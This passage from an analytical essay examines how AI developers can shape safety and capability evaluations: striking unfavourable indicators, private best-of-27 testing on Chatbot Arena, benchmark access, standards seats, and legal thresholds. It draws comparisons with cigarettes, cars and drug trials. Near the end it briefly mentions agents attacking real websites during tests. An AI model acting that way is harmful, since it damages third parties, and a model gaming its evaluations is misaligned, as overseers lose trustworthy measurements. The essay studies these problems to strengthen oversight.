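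Measuring only the risk a model adds to existing tools is reasonable for one model but works less well for a series of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9% of novices can complete a dangerous task with existing tools, and that a model fails if it adds more than 5 points. The first company releases a model that raises the rate to 12%. That model now counts as an existing tool, so the next company may go to 15% and the one after that to 18%. Each model passes because it adds only 3 points, but together they double the share of novices who succeed. A fixed limit of 14% would have stopped the second model.

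Time limits can also exclude indicators, even if nobody argues against them. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, usually under contracts the public never sees. Legal duties do not necessarily remove this influence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require evaluation before release by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Under such a rule, an indicator that takes too long to measure would not inform the release decision, and a developer could exclude more indicators by handing over documents slowly.

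Self-restraint is the hardest route to study because an indicator that the evaluator never proposed leaves no trace, whereas a developer's request to drop one may at least leave an email. Kalkar and colleagues say that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few frontier companies, which gives evaluators a motive for restraint. An evaluator who expects a fight over publication may also prefer indicators that are unlikely to start one. These motives don't show that evaluators have actually held back.

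### What striking three indicators can do

Suppose an evaluator has ten equally valid indicators of a model's safety. Each gives a failure rate, and the rates are normally distributed with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The evaluator passes the model if the average of the ten rates is below 9%, so a model like this typically fails.

The ten failure rates are draws from a normal distribution, so their expected values, from highest to lowest, are about 16.2%, 14.0%, 12.6%, 11.5%, 10.5%, 9.5%, 8.5%, 7.4%, 6.0% and 3.8%. The developer knows these scores and persuades the evaluator that the three indicators with the highest failure rates are too noisy to use.

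The three worst scores lie on average 1.539, 1.001 and 0.656 standard deviations above the mean, which makes 3.196 in total. The expected deviations of all ten add up to zero, so the other seven must lie a total of 3.196 standard deviations below the mean. Their expected average is therefore:

10 − 4 × (3.196 ÷ 7) ≈ 8.2%

The model now passes, and no number in the report is false. It would have passed even if only the two worst had been struck, because the remaining eight average about 8.7%.

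These are averages, and any single result also depends on luck. If an evaluator repeatedly drew ten new indicators, the model would pass on all ten about 21% of the time. With the three worst removed from each draw, it would pass about 73% of the time.

In this example, the expected average changes only because the developer knows the scores. If somebody strikes three indicators without knowing how the model did on them, the expected average stays at 10%. Asking for objections before the official test may not help much, though, because a developer can run similar tests in private and learn which indicators to object to.

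Developers have the most to gain from removing indicators when different measures of the same danger give very different results. Removing the worst three of ten lowers the average by about 0.46 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 1 point instead of 4, the average would fall only to about 9.5% and the model would still fail.

The excuse may also be partly true. Noisy indicators produce extreme scores more often than reliable ones, so the three with the worst scores could well be noisier than the rest. But noise also makes some scores too good, and an honest clean-up would remove some of those as well. Readers can therefore check whether a developer's complaints ever remove favorable scores. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified gets a mixed result on this check.

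### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath measures capability, using the share of difficult mathematics problems that a model solves as its indicator. The research organisation Epoch AI built it with funding from OpenAI, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the funding.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* made the terms public in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

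Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of announcing its new model, o3. Epoch then named OpenAI as its sponsor but did not mention OpenAI's ownership and access. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) covered the reaction once those details came out.

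Epoch conceded that it should have told its contributors more, and promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and access from the start. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's associate director said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. He also pointed out that AI companies benefit from having tests their models have not been trained on. But companies also benefit from high scores, and a verbal agreement is a weak safeguard for a benchmark whose results they advertise.

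The documents establish that OpenAI paid for the problems, owned them, could see most of the solutions and for a time controlled whether the public knew about this. They don't establish that OpenAI trained on the problems. Training on them would have inflated its score without changing the indicator, which would be a serious fault but a different one from a developer capturing the choice of indicators.

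OpenAI's influence on the criteria is more uncertain. Epoch credits the company with "technical expertise" as well as funding, which might mean anything from advice on file formats to a say in what kind of problem to include. OpenAI also commissioned a later set of harder problems. A company that pays for tests can get more of the tests it finds useful without changing how any of them are scored, and there may be no comparable customer for tests it would rather not take. This is an inference from who funded the work, and Epoch might have written much the same problems for another sponsor.

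Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to part of the benchmark, whose corrected June 2026 version has 338 problems. It also publishes a conflict-of-interest statement. These disclosures let readers discount an OpenAI score, but they don't give rival companies access to the problems OpenAI can see.

### Picking the best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena, which LMArena runs, measures popularity. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then estimates each model's strength from the votes, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

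*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants of a model on the site and published only one score. Meta had 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. The study found no private models from academic laboratories.

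When a developer picks the highest-scoring of several variants, the expected score rises even if all the variants are equally good, because scores vary partly by chance. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

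LMArena rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said that so far in 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Many of the critics work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had disclosed this, and said that Cohere had never tested private variants before their experiments. LMArena's count also included models that handle images, so the two sides may have been counting different things.

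They also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which private testing raised the best score by about 50 to 100 points, a figure that varies between passages of their paper. LMArena replied that the result came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped.

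The margins of error did overlap, but a developer exploits chance variation by choosing the best of many results. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 10. The highest of 27 equally good variants would be expected to score about two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. This rough estimate is much closer to LMArena's figure than to the simulation's upper one, but 20 points is still enough to move a model past several rivals.

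LMArena is right that fresh votes remove this kind of luck. However, it used to add a privately tested model to the leaderboard once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. The lucky votes therefore counted towards the model's first public score, which gets much of the attention. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena now plans to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive.

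New votes do not remove the advantage of releasing the variant voters really prefer. Willison, a software developer, complained that LMArena's public reply did not address this point, and that model developers have an incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the weaker scores. LMArena thinks helping developers find their best models is good. Both can be right, depending on whether the variant Arena voters prefer is also better for everyone else.

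Training on Arena data may improve a model's results on similar tests without helping much elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing either no Arena data or 70% Arena data. The models' win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but they gained little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result is not direct evidence about the live site. Singh and colleagues also estimate that access to Arena data was unequal, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth of it and 83 open-weight models sharing less than a third.

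The indicator stayed the same throughout this dispute, since voters compared answers in the usual way and the same formula scored them, but developers changed which results the public saw. The arithmetic is similar to that of the struck indicators, and it would apply equally to a safety test if a company tested 27 variants and published only the best score.

### Seats on a standards committee

Companies are more directly involved in setting the criteria when they help write standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is drafting standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally cites one of these standards, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Anyone who wants a lenient indicator therefore has an incentive to get it into a standard.

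*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, counts the committee's members and concludes that the technology industry dominates it. Of the 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55% in total (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). An academic study, *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also describes the vast majority of those involved as representatives of the AI industry.

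These shares are a poor measure of influence over the criteria. The 143 members are a small part of the effort; *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports over 1,000 contributing experts, spread over five working groups and the national standards bodies. Companies also want different things. A hospital supplier might welcome a strict test of the AI models it buys, while the firm that sells them might not. And a member can sit on a committee for years without getting a sentence into the text.

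A better measure would trace each proposal to its author and check whether it reached the final standard. The campaigners complained that they couldn't do this because the committee published no minutes or list of participants and bound its members to confidentiality. The European Commission replied in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards bodies and part of a mandatory code of conduct. The group also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Ombudsman raised the matter with the Commission's president in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

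The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) explains that any stakeholder in a member country can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, even without belonging to a standards body. It also reports that the committee will strictly limit the time for dealing with comments. This probably favours companies with full-time standards staff over a union that has one person reading drafts between other jobs, although that is a guess.

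A similar dispute surrounds the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accuses large technology companies of using privileged access to the drafting to weaken the rules. The group opposes industry influence, and better access alone would not prove its accusation. But the drafters published several versions of the Code, so in this case researchers can at least look for passages that became weaker and check who had wanted them changed. Even if companies had asked for those changes, the drafters may have made them because they were persuaded by the argument, not because they gave in to pressure.

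### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

A threshold in a law can influence which indicators evaluators build. On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly shown members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

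Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but could not do so itself.

The list of causes matters at least as much as the number of deaths. If a popular chatbot recommended a dangerous combination of medicines and 500 people seemed likely to die, that would be ten times the limit. But the bill as reported would give the government no power to block the model, because bad medical advice is not among the three causes. Evaluators could still test for it, but they would have less reason to, and companies would have less reason to pay them, because the finding would have no legal consequence.

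Kalkar and colleagues refer to this problem as "a developer-defined evaluation agenda". Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would also override some state laws, including rules on outside audits. States would then have less room to set their own criteria.

But Anthropic does not appear to have invented the threshold. Business Today reports that the draft mirrors wording in Californian laws, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Roll Call had also described a congressional bill with the same two figures before news of Anthropic's draft appeared. Anthropic's endorsement does not show that it wrote the law, and elected legislators had adopted these numbers. They may have listened to developers first, but that would need separate evidence.

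The wording is better evidence of what Anthropic may have changed. The congressional bill required a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material", while Anthropic's draft reportedly requires it to be foreseeable and imminent. A model that could help a skilled group build a biological weapon over the next two years may well pose a material risk, but a company's lawyers could argue that the risk is not imminent. An evaluator would then need evidence about how soon an attack might happen, which is far harder to get than evidence about what the model can do.

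Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two definitions serve different purposes. The congressional definition determined what companies had to cover in their published safety frameworks, while Anthropic's determines when the government may stop a model. Laws normally set a higher bar for banning something than for requiring a report on it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done, but weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act.

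Anthropic had also argued for much of this in public. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for legal power to block dangerous models, independent evaluation and large fines, and proposed rules for four kinds of catastrophic risk. The rules would apply to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, so they would cover Anthropic itself. A company can sincerely want strict rules for the dangers it worries about and still draw attention away from other dangers. The documents can't show whether Anthropic chose its priorities because they suit it.

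### What would prove it

OpenAI could see the FrontierMath problems, Meta could try 27 variants, and companies held many of the seats on JTC 21. These cases show opportunity for influence or unequal access. The draft bill is stronger evidence of influence because a developer proposed a criterion, though Congress had not adopted it. None of these cases shows what the criteria would have been without the developer's involvement.

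Public drafting offers one way to test whether developers influence the choice of indicators. NIST published its *Outline* (2025) of a testing standard before receiving the comments it invited, and said that submissions would become part of the public record. Once a full draft of the standard appears, researchers could list every request, check which ones NIST accepted, and compare the success of AI developers with that of universities, unions and civil-rights groups. The project's first draft covered documentation instead of testing, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), so this comparison had to wait.

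A higher success rate for developers would not settle the question, because they have more staff and may write better comments. The researchers could account for this by having outside experts rate each comment's technical merit with the names removed, then comparing only comments of similar quality. They would also have to record whether each change made a test easier or harder to pass. NIST's standard may provide little evidence, since a general framework may contain few indicators that anyone could loosen.

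An experiment could answer the question more directly. Researchers would run a large set of safety indicators on a model and keep the results secret. They would then ask many small panels of evaluators to choose a shorter test from the same set, with each panel assigned at random to one of three conditions:

- The panel works alone.
- The panel gets advice from people playing the developer, who know the model well but not its scores.
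- The panel gets advice from people who know both the model and its scores, and who earn a bonus if it passes.

If the panels in the last group chose indicators with lower failure rates than the panels that worked alone, the advice would have shifted the criteria in the developer's favour. The middle group would help separate the effect of technical knowledge from the effect of knowing the scores. Researchers should also plant known flaws in the model and count how many each test catches, because a developer's advice might make a test both easier to pass on average and better at finding real faults.

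The ten-indicator example suggests how large such an experiment would need to be. If panels otherwise chose seven of the ten at random, the standard deviation of their averages would be about 0.8 points. Full steering would move the average by 1.8 points, and about five panels in each group would probably be enough to detect it. If advisers managed only a fifth of that effect, the researchers would need about 80 panels in each group, which would mean recruiting several hundred willing evaluators. Advisers motivated by a bonus may also behave quite differently from a company with a product launch at stake.

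Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence from real evaluations with little extra work. An evaluator could write down its intended criteria and give them to a third party before speaking to the developer. Researchers could then compare these with the criteria in the published report. A single comparison would prove little, since the evaluator might have changed its mind for good reasons, but it would be hard to explain the changes that way if nearly all of them, across fifty evaluations, made the test easier.

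Even this would not detect self-restraint, because a cautious evaluator would leave the awkward indicator out of the deposited version too. To detect it, researchers would have to ask equally qualified people who will never need the company's cooperation to write criteria for the same model, then look for indicators that the usual evaluators left out. They could also check whether an evaluator's choices become milder as its access comes up for renewal.

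## What happened when other industries helped write their own tests

Regulators and researchers have tested cigarettes, cars and medicines for decades, often using methods that manufacturers wrote, influenced or learned to exploit. In each case, someone eventually compared the test results with outside evidence, which is seldom possible yet for AI safety tests. Arthritis researchers, by contrast, let patients help choose what drug trials measure.

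### Cigarettes

A smoking machine takes puffs of a fixed size and length at fixed intervals, and a laboratory measures the amounts of tar and nicotine in the smoke, known as the cigarette's yields. Governments based legal limits on these yields, and manufacturers used low yields to sell cigarettes as "light" or "mild".

The standard method belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which set up a tobacco committee in 1968. CORESTA, a research body dominated by tobacco companies, did much of the technical work. It developed and tried out the methods, and the ISO committee turned them into international standards. Only seven of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting, not counting two from the secretariat, said they represented a national standards body.

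Government laboratories also wanted to take part. The minutes of a 1996 CORESTA meeting record a proposal that CORESTA first settle the methods for roll-your-own tobacco and then invite these laboratories to help validate them. The laboratories could have found errors in the measurements, but would have had no say in what to measure.

The machines that test cigarettes don't smoke the way people do. Many "light" cigarettes have small holes in the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke. The holes stay open in the machine, but smokers cover some of them with their lips or fingers, and can puff harder if they get too little nicotine. British American Tobacco marketed its Barclay cigarette, which had air channels along the filter, as having 1 mg of tar, but it yielded 5 mg when the channels were blocked.

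Philip Morris, a competitor, protested that the standard method was unsuitable for Barclay's filter. British American Tobacco replied that smokers got more tar from every ventilated cigarette than the machine measured, and that the gap was simply larger for Barclay. After years of argument at ISO meetings, the companies agreed in 1989 that CORESTA would develop a new method for filters like Barclay's and leave measurements of conventional filters unchanged. Neither company had reason to fight a rule that made all their cigarettes look milder, so their rivalry had the same limits as competition among the developers behind AILuminate.

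The clearest evidence of influence concerns a legal limit. In 1990 a European directive limited cigarettes to 15 mg of tar. Manuel Bourlas, a senior manager at Philip Morris, wrote in a 1993 memo that the company had seen the limit coming by 1988 and had assembled a team from 23 countries to harmonise the test methods. The resulting ISO method lowered the measured tar yield of a 16 mg cigarette by about 1 mg. The measured yield of Marlboros sold in Europe fell from about 15.5 mg to about 14.5 mg, and Bourlas stressed that the company had not changed the product.

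No AI case has evidence this direct. A company's own memo links the company to a change in the test method, and the same cigarette exceeded the limit before the change and fell below it afterwards. However, a manager may exaggerate his team's achievements, and there are good reasons to harmonise test methods. Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, disputes the broader claim that the industry developed the method unilaterally, and complains that critics rely on a few highly selective quotations from company memos.

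Public bodies can accept a poor indicator too. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a slightly different version of the machine test in 1967. It was meant to compare cigarettes when smoked by a machine, not to measure how much tar a person inhales, but companies used the numbers to suggest that some cigarettes were healthier.

Scientists had known for decades that machine yields understated what smokers took in, and the industry had paid for some of the studies. The industry's role in setting the standards became much clearer when U.S. legal settlements made the companies' internal documents public. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* lists the episode as an example of an industry influencing the tools researchers use to measure its products.

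Canada responded by adding a second machine test with more intense smoking. This gives a more realistic range of yields, but it still only ranks cigarettes. In 2000, a meeting sponsored by the World Health Organization recommended removing tar and nicotine yields from packs, along with words such as "light".

### Cars

European carmakers mostly exploited a test that already existed. In the test, a car drives on rollers in a laboratory through a set pattern of speeds while instruments measure its carbon dioxide emissions, which are proportional to the fuel it burns. The old pattern, the New European Driving Cycle, took its final form in the 1990s. In 2009 the EU set mandatory emission limits based on this test, with penalties for manufacturers that exceeded them.

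The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked how far the official figures differ from emissions on the road. It defines the gap as:

(on-road emissions − official emissions) ÷ official emissions

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The data came from company fuel cards, magazine road tests and websites such as Spritmonitor, where drivers record how much fuel they buy. The gap between official and on-road emissions grew from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for those from 2017. Average official emissions fell by 30% over that period, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, but estimated on-road emissions fell by only about 10%, from 182 to 163.

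People who record every tank of fuel may drive differently from other people. That could bias the size of the gap, but it would explain the gap's growth only if the website had attracted a different kind of driver each year. The Spritmonitor results also matched a German survey designed to represent the whole population.

Manufacturers supplied one important input to the test, the road load, which is the resistance that the rollers apply to imitate air drag and friction. Independent testers measured higher values than manufacturers had submitted. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that road load accounts for more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory account for more than half. Laboratories also ran the test with the air conditioning off. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which is consistent with engineers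 optimising new cars for the test.

Manufacturers could do all this without any say in the test. The cycle was older than the mandatory limits, so probably nobody designed it to help carmakers meet them. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) says that the cycle was not originally meant to measure average fuel consumption, and that manufacturers seemed to be using flexibilities the rules permitted. The EU's mistake was to attach penalties to an old test without closing its loopholes. Companies that reported realistic figures then had to spend more to meet the limits than companies that didn't.

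In 2017 the EU began replacing the old cycle with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure, which represents real driving better. For cars registered in 2018, ICCT found a gap of 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one. But the gap soon began to grow again. ICCT had warned in 2015 that this might happen if the new test had loopholes of its own.

The EU also required new cars to carry fuel meters from 2021. According to the European Commission, national authorities must now check the official values by testing cars already in use. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) uses the meter readings of about 8 million cars to calculate the more recent gaps in the table.

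| Cars registered in | Test | On-road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Several sources combined | 8% |
| 2017 | Old | Several sources combined | 39% |
| 2018 | Old | Drivers' records | 33% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' records | 8% |
| 2021–2023 | New | Drivers' records | 11–12% |
| 2021 | New | Fuel meters | 18% |
| 2023 | New | Fuel meters | 19% |
| 2021, plug-in hybrids | New | Fuel meters | 265% |
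| 2023, plug-in hybrids | New | Fuel meters | 401% |

The size of the gap depends on the data as well as the test. Using drivers' records, the ICCT had earlier estimated a gap of 14% for 2022, slightly above the newer figure. By either estimate, the new test is much better than the old one for ordinary petrol and diesel cars.

The gap between official and actual emissions is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which run on petrol or on a battery that the owner charges. Their official emissions depend on an assumption about how much of their driving is electric, so the figure can be wrong even if the laboratory measures both modes perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and none on electricity. If its official figure is based on 85% electric driving, that figure is 22.5 grams. If owners actually drive electrically only 25% of the time, the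 car emits 112.5 grams, five times as much.

The EU corrected this assumption in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027. In June 2026, electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* reported that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. Whoever proposed it, the suspension would change the procedure in favor of manufacturers that sell many plug-in hybrids.

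Independent checks may help limit gaming. Between 2001 and 2014, the gap grew more slowly in the United States and Japan than in the EU, according to ICCT (2017). American rules already required independent bodies to test randomly chosen production cars, according to ICCT (2016), which recommended the same for Europe. But the countries also used different driving cycles, so the comparison can't show how much the checks contributed.

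### Medicines

A company that sponsors a drug trial often designs it too. It may choose the rival drug, the dose of each, the patients and which outcome to measure, so it can influence the criteria more directly than a carmaker could.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The result for harms was too uncertain to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

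The review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). But the review itself rates the evidence on whether products work as only moderate in quality, and the evidence on overall conclusions as low.

The usual measures of trial quality did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on randomisation and patient follow-up, and better on blinding, which means keeping doctors and patients from knowing who gets which drug. A company can therefore run a trial well and still choose a question whose answer is likely to favour its product.

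In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. They removed the drugs' names and doses from 30 abstracts of industry-sponsored trials and asked two doctors which drug each abstract favoured. The doctors agreed every time, and they chose the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

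Dose was one likely reason. Evidence from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more side effects without working better. Some trials run by competitors allowed up to 12 mg, while some run by risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. In a short trial, a sponsor could also gain by raising the rival drug's dose slowly, because patients then spent less time on the full dose.

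The choice of patients and outcomes could also favor a company's drug. If a trial enrolls people whom an older drug has already failed to help, and then uses that drug as the comparator, the newer drug starts with an advantage. A company whose drug rarely causes weight gain can make weight the main outcome and choose a rival known to cause weight gain. The result will be true, but predictable without a trial. Two trials used a lenient threshold, under which a drug could count as no worse than its rival with little more than 60% of the rival's effect.

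Heres and colleagues admit they can't prove any of these choices changed a result. They found most of the possible biases subtle and did not think companies had set out to mislead. Industry trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which were too small to detect a difference. The nine independently funded trials in their sample had between nine and 113 patients per group.

Later evidence makes the role of dose more plausible. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Clozapine beat risperidone only at doses above 400 mg a day, and several of the trials that Heres and colleagues criticised had used lower average doses. Olanzapine also did better than risperidone, and risperidone better than quetiapine. This order contradicts the last claim in the circular ranking in the 2006 paper's title,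 that quetiapine beats olanzapine.

Medical journals and regulators have tried to make such choices easier to see through reporting checklists and public trial registers. Heres and colleagues also suggest asking the maker of the rival drug what dose to use, because it knows the drug best. People who compare AI models could similarly let each developer recommend the harness settings for its own model. This approach works for drugs because both companies want their own drug to do well, but a developer may not want its model to do well on a test for dangerous abilities.

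### Arthritis trials

Rheumatologists had trouble combining the results of European and North American trials of arthritis drugs because the trials measured different outcomes, a problem that had little to do with sponsors. *The COMET Handbook* traces the OMERACT network (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology) to this problem. OMERACT held its first conference in 1992. It agrees on core sets, which are short lists of outcomes that every trial of a disease should measure.

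*OMERACT* (Tugwell, Boers and colleagues, 2007) describes a network in which expert working groups prepare recommendations from the available data, and participants at a conference held every two years try to reach consensus on them. An executive committee runs the network. Patients had no active part in the process for the first ten years.

The early core sets left out outcomes that mattered to patients, including sleep, morning stiffness and especially fatigue. *Psychometric properties of the single-item measure, severity of worst tiredness* reports estimates that 42% to 90% of people with rheumatoid arthritis suffer from fatigue, and that only pain bothers them more. If a drug reduced a patient's joint swelling but left them too tired to work, a trial that followed the core set would have recorded only the improvement.

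Patients joined the OMERACT conferences in 2002. Kirwan and de Wit (2011), in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, count 46 participants from 12 countries, with seven conditions. OMERACT added fatigue to the core set for rheumatoid arthritis, and many trials now measure it. Kirwan and de Wit rely partly on their own experience of OMERACT and may be inclined to favor it, but anyone can check whether fatigue is in the core set.

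Arthritis patients identified an important outcome that specialists had missed, and they gained a lasting role in the process. This is stronger support for including affected people than the erasure workshops, where participants mostly agreed with a definition that experts had already written.

For that role to be real, patients needed information before each conference and training and support during it. Some had to debate doctors they might depend on for treatment, and the organisers had to deal with confidentiality. Kirwan and de Wit say that patients still had too small a part in the working groups that meet between conferences. Those groups prepare the recommendations, so a patient who attends only the conference may arrive after the experts have narrowed the options.

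Arthritis researchers made room for patients without excluding drug companies from the whole field. GRAPPA, a research group on psoriatic arthritis, includes company representatives among its members. *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research* describes how GRAPPA and OMERACT together revised the core set of outcomes for that disease. Five patients joined the working group, another sat on the steering group, and focus groups in seven countries gathered other patients' views. The patients could influence the outcomes while experts were still choosing them.

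Drug companies probably had less reason to oppose measuring fatigue than carmakers had to oppose a realistic driving test. A core set of outcomes applies to every manufacturer's drug, and a company whose drug relieves fatigue can advertise that. OMERACT's history therefore doesn't show that patients could have added an outcome that the whole industry opposed.

### Applying the lessons to AI

The car case suggests that keeping developers out of the drafting won't protect an AI test for long. Once a result affects sales or regulation, developers will look for ways to improve it, including ways that don't make the model safer. Secret prompts make the test harder to game, and an independent evaluator can test the model that customers use, much as American authorities test cars from the production line. The evaluator still has to check whether better scores correspond to less harm, which is where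 AI differs most from cars.

A meter can measure the same gas from a car in the laboratory and on the road, but many AI harms leave no comparable record. Someone who puts off seeing a doctor because a chatbot was reassuring may never connect the delay with the conversation, and a bank may not know whether a scammer used a model. Developers could count harmful answers in real use, but they would need a definition of harm, and using the benchmark's definition would repeat any mistake in it. Developers also hold most of the conversations, and users may reasonably object if developers share them with a regulator. Europe faced a milder form of this privacy problem with its fuel meters, and it lets owners refuse to have the data collected during repairs and inspections.

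Tests for catastrophic risks are even harder to check against real outcomes. Researchers found the gap between official and real-world fuel use by averaging over many cars, but nobody can compare the results of a bioweapons test with the number of attacks that models have caused, and hopefully there will never be enough attacks to do so. The best available check may be an experiment on an earlier step, such as whether novices with a model do better at harmless laboratory tasks than novices without one. This can show that a test is a poor measure of how much a model helps, but not how often somebody would use that help to kill people. Less severe failures provide a little more data, such as the cases this year in which agents attacked real websites during tests.

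AI models also change much faster than the products in these cases. The ICCT began studying the fuel gap in 2012, the new test arrived in 2017, and fuel meters became compulsory in 2021. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship within months. By the time anyone had collected several years of outcomes for a model, few people would still be using it, and its successor might fail in different ways.

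Changing a test often would help it keep up, but it makes results harder to compare. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) used a conversion factor of 1.21 between Europe's two driving tests to calculate that official emissions fell by 19.5% between 2009 and 2022, compared with 5.8% on the road. AI tests may have no such stable factor. Better memory features multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by about 2.9, but Astra's best score on the private games by only about 1.6. The games and settings were not identical, but evaluators who change a harness would be wise to run both versions on each new model instead of converting old scores.

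Harms change more slowly than AI models do. OMERACT needed years to add fatigue to its core set, but the addition remained useful when new drugs appeared because patients still had fatigue. Similarly, a group of fraud victims could spend a year deciding which losses and forms of deception a test should cover. Evaluators could then write new tasks for each model without repeating that discussion.

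## Procedures that let developers advise without deciding

Much of the tobacco companies' influence on the tar test became public only through legal settlements. An AI evaluator can record developers' advice from the start and ensure that someone else always decides what to do with it. Evaluators already do parts of this. There is very little evidence on whether it reduces developers' influence, so the best way to judge each procedure is to ask how a determined developer would get around it.

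### Before testing

The evaluator should draft the criteria before asking the developer for comments. People who start from a developer's list tend to argue about the items on it and may never notice what it leaves out. The draft also serves as a record of any indicators that are later removed.

Some of the draft will be wrong, because an outsider may not know, for example, that customers run the model with compaction. The evaluator can save some work by first asking the developer factual questions, such as which tools the released product includes, and asking what to measure only after the draft exists. Affected people also need to take part in the drafting, not only after the experts have a shortlist. Drafting first doesn't prevent self-restraint, which can affect even the first version.

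The developer then comments in writing, and the evaluator logs every comment and reply for publication with the results. An entry for an invented case might contain:

- *Request.* The developer wants to drop an indicator of how often the model helps novices make a toxin.
- *Reason and evidence.* Two graders disagreed about 30% of the answers, and the developer supplies their marks.
- *Knowledge of the score.* The developer has already run this indicator on the model.
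- *Decision.* The evaluator keeps the indicator and adds a third grader.

The line about the score is easy to forget but may be the most useful, because dropping indicators shifts the expected result only if someone knows how the model did on them. A developer could lie about this, but a false written statement is riskier for a company than silence.

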